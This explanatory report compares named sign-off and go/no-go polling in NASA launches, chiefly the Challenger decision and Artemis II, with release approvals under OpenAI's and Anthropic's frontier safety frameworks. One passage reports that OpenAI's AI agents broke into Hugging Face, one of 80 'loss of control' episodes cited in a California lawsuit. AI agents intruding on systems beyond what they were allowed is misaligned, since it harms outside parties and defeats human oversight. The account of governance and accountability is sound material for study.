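# Named sign-off and personal accountability in space launch and AI release decisions

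## What it means to put a name to a launch or a release

A sign-off is a recorded statement, spoken or written, in which a named person approves or vouches for a decision before it takes effect. Before NASA launches astronauts, contractors and managers sign readiness certificates for the hardware they oversee, and during the countdown the people responsible for each system answer "go" or "no go" on a recorded voice loop. Some companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted a version of this practice. Their published safety rules require a named officer, usually the chief executive, to approve a model's release or the risk assessment behind it.

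The effect of a named sign-off on the decision is less clear than the habit of requiring one suggests. A person who expects to explain a launch afterwards may read the test data more closely or insist on a missing test, which would improve the decision. The sign-off may also do no more than make it easier to find the person responsible. The signature doesn't show whether it improved the decision, and after an accident it identifies who approved the launch either way. A signer who starts refusing more launches of every kind, including safe ones, has become more cautious but not necessarily better at telling unsafe launches from safe ones.

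The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. NASA and its contractors had certified every element of the vehicle as ready to fly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had followed the review process in a procedural sense. It still called the launch decision flawed, because the people who made it lacked information that engineers below them had.

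### The shuttle's review chain in January 1986

NASA called the process the Flight Readiness Review. It moved up through four levels, from the contractors at Level IV to headquarters at Level I.

| Level | Who held it for the Challenger flight | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| IV | The contractors; for the solid rocket boosters, Joseph Kilminster of Morton Thiokol | Each certified in writing that its own hardware was ready |
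| III | Project managers at NASA's centres; for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy of Marshall Space Flight Center | They received the contractors' certificates and endorsed them |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, programme manager, at Johnson Space Center | He received the certification of every element of the shuttle |
| I | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator for Space Flight, at headquarters | He chaired the final review and declared the flight ready |

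The Associate Administrator started the process with a directive that set the dates. For Challenger, Moore sent his on 13 December 1985, and Kennedy, Johnson and Marshall issued their own in the first days of January. After the contractors' certifications, Marshall added a presentation to its centre director, while Kennedy's centre director chaired a separate review of the launch facilities. Each element then formally confirmed to Level II that it had completed manufacture, assembly, test and checkout, and passed up the contractor's certification that design and performance met the standard. The Level I review took place about two weeks before a launch and included NASA's chief engineer, the programme manager, the centre directors, the project managers and senior people from the contractors. Challenger's was on 15 January. On 23 January Moore issued a directive that the flight was ready,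 subject to the completion of open work and a satisfactory countdown.

The Mission Management Team took over responsibility for readiness 48 hours before launch and kept it until the crew had left the landed orbiter and technicians had made the vehicle safe. It met formally on 25 January, one day before the scheduled launch, to close open items and discuss new anomalies and the weather. Nobody there raised a technical issue. After crosswinds stopped an attempt on the 27th, managers asked everyone involved about launching within 24 hours, and no one reported a constraint on the boosters. That afternoon the team discussed a forecast in the low twenties Fahrenheit. They talked about water drains and the fire suppression system at the pad, but no one mentioned the O-rings, which seal the joints between the booster's segments.

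The silence about the O-rings began well before that afternoon. Since December 1982 NASA had classed them as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no back-up and their failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. After a flight in 1985 came back with an eroded secondary seal, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on later flights, and then waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone had known and that the review record would show it. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the record for this flight, including the certificate that Kilminster signed on 9 January, the endorsement that he and Mulloy signed on the 15th, and the "several inches of paper" from the whole chain of reviews.

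Aldrich told the investigators, as a partial explanation, that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly report came to his office to be closed. Any chain of certificates has this weakness, even if no one lies. Each manager signs largely on the basis of what the level below chose to write down, and the manager at the top signs for the most while seeing the least of the hardware directly.

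### Frontier safety frameworks

AI developers have nothing as old or as layered as this. Some have a frontier safety framework, a company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three frameworks, describes a shared core: tests of what a model can do, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment; conditions for halting if the protections fall short; and an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

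Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research) and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, for cybersecurity, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was already revising the rules by then.

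A framework of this kind needs human judgement at several points. Somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because OpenAI treats test scores as evidence to weigh alongside everything else it knows. People also have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to approve the deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes one safety review before a model may move from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release to outsiders. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also requires approvals on a regular schedule. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer must first approve.

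### Four acts under one signature

People use "signing off" to mean at least four things. The loosest is recommending, or giving advice that someone else may reject. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Later that night, Thiokol's management reversed that recommendation in a signed telefax, which was also only a recommendation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, also makes recommendations. It judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and under the framework OpenAI's leadership ["can approve or reject"](#) its advice.

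Certifying is narrower and commits a person to more. The certifier vouches for the state of something he is responsible for. Kilminster's certificate of 9 January covered one set of boosters and did not address whether NASA should fly on a freezing morning. The AI companies have no close equivalent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts do the work of a certifier when they assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, but the procedure has no step where each expert signs for a part.

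Moore's directive of 23 January approved the launch as a whole. Someone giving this kind of approval need not have inspected any component, but he vouches for the judgement that the parts work together and that the remaining risk is worth taking. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give this kind of approval when they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it.

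A veto lets one person or body stop the decision alone. George Hardy, deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, came closest to giving anyone a veto on the night before Challenger's launch. He said he disliked Thiokol's advice but would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. As long as Thiokol held to its "no", its advice worked much like a veto, though it rested on Hardy's word during a telephone conference. Anthropic's policy contains a closer equivalent for one situation. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects some of the company's directors, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Either can therefore block it. Ordinarily, the two bodies hear of the decision only after the chief executive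 and the officer have made it.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that four groups should each have to sign off on a risky deployment. It claims that such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch, "where the engineers could advise but lacked a veto". The engineers did lack a veto, but their employer, Thiokol, had something close to one and gave it up within a few hours. Whether the rule would have worked therefore depends a good deal on who inside Thiokol would have held the power to refuse.

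### Accountability, responsibility, blame and liability

In this report, responsibility means the duty that comes with a post. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the company's policy, whether or not anyone asks how it is going. A company can also hold a responsibility. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, assigns compliance with California's frontier AI law to a corporate entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and names no individual.

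Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets these out as successive steps and notes that the consequences can be good as well as bad. On this definition, signing a document makes someone accountable only if somebody else has the standing to question the signer and the means to attach consequences to the answer.

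Blame is the judgement, after a bad outcome, that a person was at fault. It needs no procedure, so newspapers or colleagues can assign it as readily as an inquiry can. Liability is a legal penalty or debt that can fall on a person or a company. In November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general cited the break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of 80 episodes that showed a "loss of control". Such a suit seeks to establish the company's liability, which is separate from whether any officer who approved a decision was at fault.

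Jesse Moore was responsible and accountable for the launch decision, but the Commission that examined him after the accident placed little blame on him. He was responsible because readiness was his to approve. He was also accountable, and had to answer in public when the Commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked him and three other officials whether they had known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. All four said they had not. The Commission accepted that the crucial information had never reached Moore. It mainly faulted managers at Marshall, who tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them up, and Thiokol's management, which had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. The Commission was not a court, so it could not impose liability on anyone.

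A stricter judge might have put more blame on Moore. The Commission also found that NASA had no system requiring every level of management to consider launch constraints and their waivers, and it is fair to ask the people who run a programme why it lacks one. That judge would fault Moore for approving a launch at the end of a chain of management that could leave him uninformed, which is a different failing from ignoring a warning he had heard.

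## The go/no-go poll and what a spoken "go" commits a person to

Jesse Moore declared Challenger ready five days before it flew. A certificate that early can't cover launch-day problems such as a gust of wind or a frozen pipe, so NASA asks again, aloud, closer to launch. In a go/no-go poll, the official in charge calls on each responsible position in turn over a voice loop, a shared channel that NASA records. Each person answers "go" or "no-go" for their own system. After a "no-go", the launch team holds the countdown and works on the problem. If the problem outlasts that day's launch window, the period when the vehicle may lift off, officials scrub the attempt.

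At Kennedy in 1986, two sets of officials shared this authority. Arnold Aldrich, who chaired the Mission Management Team, described the split in testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident on 27 February. The launch director, Gene Thomas, continued the countdown as long as conditions were normal according to the documents. Aldrich and Moore dealt with anything unusual.

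Thomas worked mainly from the launch commit criteria, a written list of limits that the vehicle, the weather and the launch site have to meet. NASA also required crosswinds to stay below 15 knots at Kennedy's runway, where the orbiter would have to land if it turned back soon after lift-off. On 27 January the crosswinds rose above that limit, and NASA called off the attempt. Nobody had to argue that the wind was dangerous, because NASA had set the limit long before.

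A "no-go" that lasts an hour might have no lasting effect, but one that continues past the end of the launch window rules out a launch that day. Challenger's window on the 28th ran for three hours, from 9:30 to 12:30, because NASA limited how long the crew could lie strapped into the cabin. Trouble at the launch site during the night used up the first hour. Aldrich couldn't simply move the launch to the warmer afternoon because the crew's sleep schedule had fixed the window several days earlier.

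### The polls for Artemis II

NASA still works this way. Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon's vicinity since 1972, left Kennedy on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts aboard (Warren, 2026, *Artemis II returns humanity to the Moon with launch on Wednesday evening*). Its managers gave a series of "go" decisions, each covering the next step.

NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) reports that the Flight Readiness Review ended on 12 March with a "go" to proceed toward a launch attempt, provided teams finished the remaining open work. At the time, the rocket was still indoors, four miles from the pad. Lori Glaze, the acting head of NASA's exploration systems directorate, said that all the teams had ["polled go to launch and fly"](#) around the Moon (Fox News, 2026). The Mission Management Team met again two days before launch. Amit Kshatriya,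 NASA's associate administrator, said afterwards that it had found nothing to prevent a launch (SpacePolicyOnline, *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting*, 2026).

At 7:33 on launch morning (Starlust, *Artemis II launch director gives official 'go'*, 2026), the launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, polled "go" for a much narrower act, loading the tanks with liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. In the last minutes an automated system took over much of the work and issued thousands of commands to valves and other equipment, so the people who had said "go" were mostly watching for a reason to stop. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) records that the management team polled "go" again on the second day of the flight, for the nearly six-minute engine burn that would send the crew toward the Moon.

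The early polls in this series call for more judgement than the late ones. In March the managers had to decide whether to practise fuelling once more. The last full rehearsal had gone well, but just afterwards engineers found that helium wasn't flowing properly to the upper part of the rocket. They traced the fault to a blocked seal and fixed it. Wattles (2026) reported in *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward...* that NASA chose not to repeat the rehearsal, partly because each fuelling wears the tanks a little and partly because Glaze didn't want to lose any days from the April window. Managers can weigh reasons like these, but a controller who answers for the hydrogen valves on launch day has a much smaller question to settle, and usually a number to settle it with.

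### What "go" leaves out

A controller who says "go" certifies that, at that moment, one system is within its written limits and nothing known about it rules out going ahead. The "go" doesn't cover the safety of the whole vehicle, which the officials running the poll judge. A controller can also say "go" and still have doubts. If a doubt concerns something with a written limit, the controller says "no-go" when the reading crosses that limit, but no fixed rule determines how other doubts should affect the answer.

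The boosters' joints had no temperature limit, and no one named a constraint on them in the half-hour poll that followed the scrub on 27 January. It would be unfair to call this answer dishonest, because the poll ended before the people with doubts had properly discussed the forecast. At about the time of the poll, Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motors at Marshall, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold. The manager telephoned Utah, where the engineers met at about 2:30 in the afternoon.

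At the two o'clock meeting, Aldrich asked each project in turn (the launch site, the orbiter, the external tank, the boosters and the main engines) how it felt about launching in the predicted cold. Each listed its concerns, and the only major one was the water pipes at the pad. Before the meeting ended, the team asked its members to keep reviewing the effects of the cold and to call if a problem arose. From then on, anyone who stayed silent was in effect still saying "go". Thiokol's engineers did object that evening, but Marshall's managers didn't pass the objection to Aldrich.

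On launch morning, a NASA inspection team measured low temperatures on the boosters but didn't report them. Charles Stevenson and B. K. Davis had gone to the pad to look for ice, and Davis took readings with an infrared thermometer. The Commission's chronology lists readings of about 25 degrees Fahrenheit on the left booster and about 8 degrees near the bottom of the right one, whose joint failed. Davis later corrected a reading near the joint to 19 degrees and thought the area had warmed to between 28 and 30 by lift-off. Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, asked Stevenson whether the team hadn't reported the booster temperatures because nothing in the launch criteria required it, and Stevenson agreed. The temperature range he knew of, 31 to 99 degrees, applied to the orbiter.

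Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53 degrees, the minimum Thiokol's engineers had asked for, if the launch criteria had included it. He said this with hindsight, so the written crosswind limit that had stopped the same vehicle the day before the launch is better evidence. Mulloy had waived the O-ring constraint without Thomas knowing, and a temperature limit could have been waived too. But it would have been harder to waive quietly, because a violation would have come up in front of the launch director on launch day.

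Davis also advised Moore and Aldrich to fly early if they were going to fly, because sunlight would loosen the ice on the structure and the platform. Other people had suggested waiting for the warmest part of the window. The choice would have changed the launch time by an hour at most, and perhaps that would have made no difference to the joint. The advice made sense for the ice, which was what Davis was answering for, and from his position the colder launch looked safer.

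### Rockwell and the ice

The ice came from taps that NASA had left running to keep the pad's pipes from bursting, because crews couldn't fully drain the water system so close to a launch. In the wind and cold, the water froze all over the service tower beside the shuttle. Stevenson's team found icicles two feet long on the level where the astronauts boarded. The ice could damage the heat-resistant tiles that protect the orbiter when it re-enters the atmosphere.

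Rockwell International had built the orbiter. Rocco Petrone, the president of its shuttle division, was in Downey, California, where his engineers had about an hour to study the problem before NASA's next meeting. They expected the wind to carry falling ice only about halfway to the orbiter, so it would land on the launch platform. But they could not predict what ice already on the platform would do when the engines lit, or whether pieces would ricochet from the tower. They also could not predict "aspiration", the air the boosters suck in at ignition, which might drag ice with it. Fifteen minutes before the meeting, Petrone telephoned his managers in Florida. By his own account, he told them to make sure NASA understood that ["Rockwell feels it is not safe to launch"](#).

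Aldrich met with perhaps 20 or 30 people at nine o'clock in a conference room one floor above the firing room. Stevenson reported first. Aldrich then asked NASA's own managers. Horace Lamberth, the head of shuttle engineering at Kennedy, said his staff had calculated that no ice from the tower would touch the orbiter, even if the wind rose from 10 knots to 15. Richard Colonna, the orbiter project manager, said that Houston's figures agreed, and that any ice that did reach the orbiter would be light and strike at a shallow angle. Aldrich called Houston's director of engineering, Tom Moser, who confirmed this. All three recommended going ahead. Stevenson's chart of where the ice would fall carried a note that it left out aspiration.

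Aldrich turned to Rockwell only after this. Robert Glaysher, the company's vice president for orbiter operations, told the Commission that he first said Rockwell ["could not 100 percent assure"](#) that it was safe to fly, and quickly changed this to "cannot assure". He said he repeated this position several times, including in his last statement at the meeting. Al Martin, Rockwell's site director, compared the icicles to the loose nuts and bolts that crews clear off the pad before every launch. A third manager, Martin Cioffoletti, said he could not predict the path of the ice on the platform. When Rogers, the Commission's chairman, asked what he had said next, Cioffoletti replied that he had said nothing more. He had assumed Aldrich would understand that Rockwell did not favour launching.

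NASA's managers recalled a milder statement. Lamberth remembered the phrase about 100 percent, which Glaysher said he had withdrawn almost at once. Lamberth told investigators that it hadn't sounded like one of Rockwell's usual "no-go" calls on safety. Aldrich recalled that Glaysher had declined to give an "unqualified go" because of a small extra risk that no one could quantify, but had not asked NASA to stop. Aldrich did not recall aspiration coming up as an issue, though Glaysher said he had listed it among the unknowns.

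The difference came partly from what each side was used to. Aldrich said Rockwell had always been properly cautious about damage to the tiles, and that NASA had flown several times with a known risk of it and made repairs afterwards, so the warning sounded familiar to him. Glaysher testified that Rockwell had never before taken the position that a launch was unsafe. Later in the same session, Aldrich said he couldn't recall an equivalent exchange with the company, which doesn't fit well with his first explanation.

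Rockwell's engineers may not have agreed with each other either. During the meeting, Moser asked John Peller, the company's vice president of engineering, whether the ice was likely to do critical damage. Peller said it was probably unlikely, but he could not prove it wouldn't. He never used the words "no-go", but he pointed out that engineers were normally asked to prove a launch safe, which this time they couldn't do.

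Aldrich passed Rockwell's "qualified position" on to Moore and recommended launching if a last inspection found no significant change in the ice. He said he wanted the inspection partly to give people time to think, and that he expected a call from someone senior at Rockwell if the company was unhappy with his decision. Petrone was disappointed to learn that the countdown was going ahead, but he did not call because he felt that Rockwell had given its opinion at the proper meeting and that he had done all he could.

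The Commission criticized both Rockwell and NASA. It found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and agreed with Aldrich that it was hard to read as a recommendation not to launch. It also noted that Rockwell had not called Aldrich after the meeting, though NASA had asked everyone to report objections about the weather. The Commission was not convinced that NASA's senior managers had properly considered the warning, and it called the decision to launch in such conditions questionable. It thought NASA appeared to have made a contractor prove that the launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, but the Commission thought there was enough of it to make launching that morning inadvisable.

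### Whether the poll forces clarity

General Donald Kutyna, another member of the Commission, argued for the poll when he questioned Petrone. He said that in the launch conferences he knew, people were either "go" or "no-go", and ["'maybe' isn't an answer"](#). He asked whether anyone had called for a "go" or "no-go" this time. Petrone couldn't say, because he hadn't been in the room. He thought a good deal depended on how the question was raised, and described the nine o'clock meeting as a technical evaluation.

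Aldrich's testimony strongly supports Kutyna's point. Aldrich said that NASA had never overruled a "no-go" from Rockwell, that it had sometimes agreed with one, and that he would not have overruled one that morning. If he was right about himself, a "no-go" from Glaysher would have stopped the launch, because by custom it was a veto, whereas "cannot assure" was only advice. The meeting was also not recorded, as a poll on the loop would have been. Aldrich told the Commission in a closed session that nobody had logged or recorded Rockwell's exact words, so the Commission had to piece them together from memory a month later. When Rogers asked whether Rockwell had signed off, Aldrich answered that there was no sign-off at that point in the countdown.

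Rockwell might not have said "no-go" even if pressed. Petrone believed the launch was unsafe, but Peller, who knew the analysis, thought serious damage unlikely, and someone with that view could honestly have said "go". The record would then not have shown his doubt. A poll makes people commit to an answer, and some will repeat the one everyone else has just given.

The conditions of the nine o'clock meeting favored that answer. Three NASA officials had endorsed the launch before the contractor spoke, the contractor was addressing its customer, and the crew was about to board. No one from Rockwell testified that any of this had swayed him, and by Glaysher's account, he held his position and even hardened his wording. The evidence for conformity is therefore circumstantial, but it is enough to make asking the doubtful party first seem like a sensible precaution that takes little effort.

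A stricter rule would treat anything short of "go" as "no-go". "Cannot assure" would then have held the Challenger countdown, and the burden of proof would have stayed with the people who wanted to fly. Holding would have been the right decision for the wrong reason, because ice did not destroy the shuttle. The rule would also have stopped other flights. Aldrich said that qualified answers about the weather were frequent, and a programme that halted for each of them would be more cautious but no better at identifying dangerous launches. Even so, the rule seems justified when the answer comes from the company that built the spacecraft and concerns a condition in which the spacecraft has never flown.

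NASA's other remedy is to invite dissent before the poll. At the Artemis II readiness review, which lasted most of two days, the chair of the Mission Management Team, John Honeycutt, left a period of quiet for anyone who wanted to object. Nobody did, Wattles reported, and the vote was unanimous. A hesitant engineer can speak up more easily there than in a roll call minutes before launch. But an invitation alone is not much protection, since the shuttle's managers had also made a practice of inviting concerns between the readiness review and the launch. A unanimous "go" also doesn't show how much risk each voter thinks they are accepting, and their estimates could differ widely. Honeycutt declined to give a figure for Artemis II, and would only say that the chance of the mission failing to go exactly to plan was probably between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2.

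Dissent seemed most likely over the heat shield. The one on the uncrewed Artemis I flight had come back in 2022 with cracks and missing pieces, and NASA flew a similar one on Artemis II with a changed return path to reduce the risk. Glaze said everyone at the review agreed that it was a good heat shield, and the astronauts listened in on the discussion. Some critics thought changing the path was not enough and could tell reporters so, but only someone on the list can give a "no-go".

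## Thiokol's signed reversal on the night before Challenger

Joseph Kilminster, Morton Thiokol's vice president for booster programmes, signed off on Challenger's boosters twice before the weather became a problem. He signed the certificate dated 9 January 1986 and, with Mulloy, the endorsement dated 15 January. Neither document mentioned the O-rings.

Engineers from Thiokol and Marshall had tested the O-rings during 1985, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the rocket motors, had briefed NASA headquarters on them that August. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the managers responsible for the certificates didn't regard the damage from earlier flights as critical. They thought there was ample margin as long as technicians leak-tested each joint at 200 pounds per square inch.

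After the accident, Aldrich searched the old review papers and found less about O-ring erosion with each flight. The booster project had once measured the erosion and reported some limited concern. Early in 1985 it only referred back to that report, and after that it noted only that erosion had happened again and didn't matter. Kilminster and Mulloy may well have signed in good faith, but signing doesn't seem to have made either of them look at the O-rings again.

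### The advice against launching

Each booster joint had two rubber O-rings, one behind the other. When the motor lit, the pressure inside bent the metal and opened the joint slightly, so a ring had to seal within about 0.17 seconds, before the gap grew. The secondary ring was already in position, but the leak test had pushed the primary ring to the wrong side of its groove, and it had to move back while hot gas eroded it. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had worked on the seals for more than five years, compared the effect to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to take over.

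At about 4 p.m. on 27 January, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, telephoned McDonald, who was in Florida as the company's senior representative at the launch. Ebeling's engineers were worried about the cold. McDonald got the latest forecast for the pad, a low of 22 degrees Fahrenheit around dawn and 26 at the planned launch time, and passed it back to Utah. He asked for a recommended minimum temperature, with reasons, and said that engineers, not programme managers, should decide it. He also wanted Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, involved.

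People from Thiokol, Marshall and Kennedy held a first teleconference at 5:45. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, understood Thiokol to be advising a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions. Lovingood suggested bringing Marshall's director, William Lucas, into the next call. He later told Reinartz that Aldrich should have some warning and that NASA shouldn't launch if Thiokol persisted. At Lucas's motel around seven, Reinartz and Mulloy told him about the coming call, and he asked them to keep him informed. Nobody told Aldrich, and Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that this had been his own decision.

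The main teleconference began at 8:45, with more than 30 people in Utah, Huntsville and Florida. NASA didn't tape it. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) on 14 February that recording such calls was not the practice. The record of what people said therefore comes from notes, memory and the charts, some handwritten, that Thiokol faxed to both NASA centres.

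Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson relied mostly on a flight from January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53°F. After that flight, Boisjoly found jet-black grease between the two rings in two joints, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, which meant hot gas had blown past the primary ring. Thompson expected Challenger's rings to be at about 29°F. Lund ended the presentation with the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

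NASA's managers had some reasonable objections. Gas had also blown past a primary ring on a flight where the rings were at 75 degrees, so cold was clearly not the only cause. Thiokol had found no leak in two small-scale tests at 30 degrees, though the test rig didn't reproduce the opening of the joint. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked. He knew only that cold was "away from goodness", and he had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber recovered its shape.

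Mulloy asked Kilminster for his own recommendation, since Kilminster normally gave it to him. Kilminster answered that he couldn't recommend launching against the engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued that their data didn't change the accepted reasons for flying. Reinartz said he had understood that the motor was qualified, or approved for use, from 40 to 90 degrees, which didn't fit with a limit of 53. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection.

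Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and asked whether NASA was supposed to wait until April. He told the Commission that people had quoted the April remark out of context, and doubted that it had gone out over the teleconference line. He said he meant that a 53-degree rule could ground the shuttle for months and deserved careful thought. That is a fair point about a permanent rule, but a weaker one about a single launch. Cecil Houston, who ran Marshall's office at Kennedy, had said during the discussion that morning temperatures in the fifties would probably return by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

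### The half-hour caucus

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. McDonald first told the Commission that it had, but two weeks later he was no longer sure whether NASA had directed the company to reassess its data or the company had offered to. Just before Thiokol went off the line, McDonald asked Kilminster to consider that the secondary ring was in a good position to seal. Hardy took this as a point in favour of launching. McDonald later said he had not meant it that way, because he had also warned that cold would slow both rings.

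The caucus lasted about half an hour, with every site on mute. According to Boisjoly, Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the Utah plant, opened by saying a management decision was necessary. Thompson walked up the table, put a pad in front of the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the colder flight and the warmer one. Each stopped when he saw he was getting nowhere. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Only Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, the general manager of the space division, took part in the final review, and they agreed to recommend the launch.

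Mason and Lund remembered a calm, factual discussion that had to end in a judgement. Mason also had new evidence that O-rings still sealed after Thiokol cut pieces up to 125 thousandths of an inch deep out of them, while the worst erosion in these joints had been 38 thousandths. He said NASA's sharp remarks had made little difference to him and might have affected the engineers more than the managers.

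Lund gave a different explanation. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly in its dealings with Marshall, but that evening it found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. He said he only noticed the change several days later. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof had been impossible because five of the joints had held. Under that standard, even a correct warning would have been rejected unless the engineers could show that failure was certain.

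The Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony supports this finding, as does McDonald's statement that he definitely felt pressure. Mason's account counts against it to some extent, because the margin for erosion was a real technical argument. But that argument didn't address the engineers' main worry. A damaged ring can seal if it gets into place in time, and they feared that a cold ring would move too slowly to do so.

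At about eleven Kilminster came back on the line and read out the reasons for launching from handwritten notes. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed or had anything to add, and nobody spoke. Marshall's managers took this as agreement. No one in Utah had polled Boisjoly. He had left the discussion feeling "badly defeated", but he believed that managers had the right to hear an engineer out and then decide, and he saw no point in trying again. The silence is still a little odd, since everyone on the line had heard Thiokol's engineers argue against launching earlier that evening, yet nobody at NASA asked them directly what had changed their minds.

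### What Kilminster signed

Hardy then asked for the recommendation in writing, according to the Commission's account and McDonald's best recollection, though Mulloy testified that he had asked for it himself. The request went beyond the company's usual practice as McDonald knew it. He said Kilminster usually signed the papers for the formal reviews, and people dealt with later issues by word of mouth.

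Thiokol's advice against launching had also reached NASA in writing, on the charts Lund presented. McDonald, Mulloy and Hardy all described the call to the Commission, and none of them mentioned anyone asking for a signature on those charts.

Kilminster's page arrived at about 11:45. Mulloy read it aloud at the 14 February session of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which also printed a copy. The table lists the page's points beside what Thiokol's people told the Commission about them.

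| What Kilminster wrote | The evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| The O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the January 1985 flight. | This was a mistake. Kilminster said later that the figure should have been 25. |
| The temperature data could not conclusively predict gas blowing past the primary ring. | Gas had blown past at both 53 and 75 degrees, but the colder flight left more soot, and blacker soot. |
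| Colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, and more gas might pass before they did. | The engineers had used the same points to argue against launching. |
| The rings could tolerate three times the erosion of the January 1985 flight. | Thiokol had tested rings with pieces cut out of them. It had no direct measurement of how long a cold ring would take to move. |
| If the primary ring did not seat, the secondary ring would, because it was already in position and the pressure would reach it before the joint opened. | Thompson testified that the joint had no working secondary ring after the first 100 to 125 thousandths of a second. |
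| Thiokol recommended launching on 28 January, and the motors would not differ significantly from those of January 1985. | The January 1985 flight had the worst blow-by on record, and the engineers had based their warning on it. |

The first half of this page could be read as an argument for waiting. Kilminster conceded that the rings would be colder, harder and slower, and that more gas might get past. He then based his case for launching on the margin for erosion and the secondary ring. But NASA's Criticality 1 rating meant that the secondary ring could not be counted on as a back-up. Mulloy answered that it would still seal in the first moments, before the joint opened, but the engineers were worried about that same timing. Joseph Sutter, a member of the Commission, said after two hours of testimony about the secondary ring that he still didn't understand whether anyone had counted on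 it.

A version of the comparison with the January 1985 motors was already on the charts that Lund presented when he advised against the launch. The engineers had concluded that they had no data to show that Challenger's motors would behave differently from the earlier ones, which had let hot gas through, so they recommended staying at 53 degrees or above. A couple of hours later, the lack of data had become a prediction that the motors would not be significantly different, and Kilminster gave it as a reason to fly.

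Kilminster did not mention that his engineers had advised against the launch earlier that evening, or that two of them had still objected during the caucus. He also gave no minimum temperature, though McDonald had asked for one that afternoon. Someone who missed the call and read only this page would have known that Thiokol had considered the cold and recommended launching, but not that the company had first advised against it.

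### McDonald's refusal

McDonald was sitting across a table from Mulloy at Kennedy when the request for a signed copy came over the line. On 25 February he testified under oath to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) that he had assumed he would have to sign because he was Thiokol's senior man at the launch. He therefore told Mulloy that he wouldn't and that the paper would have to come from the plant. By McDonald's account, Kilminster then said he would write it himself and send it that night.

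After McDonald first spoke to the Commission, the press reported that his supervisor had overruled him. McDonald said this was not true at all, and that he had chosen not to sign. Mulloy said he did not know of anyone asking McDonald to sign. He added that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness papers.

McDonald wasn't entirely consistent about the normal sign-off procedure. On 14 February he said that he was ordinarily responsible for saying whether a flight should go, and agreed that it was unusual for him not to have signed off. On the 25th he said he wasn't sure what the normal procedure was. He and Kilminster took turns at launches, and whoever was there answered aloud for Thiokol when NASA polled the contractors the day before. But he couldn't remember NASA ever asking him to sign a paper like this one.

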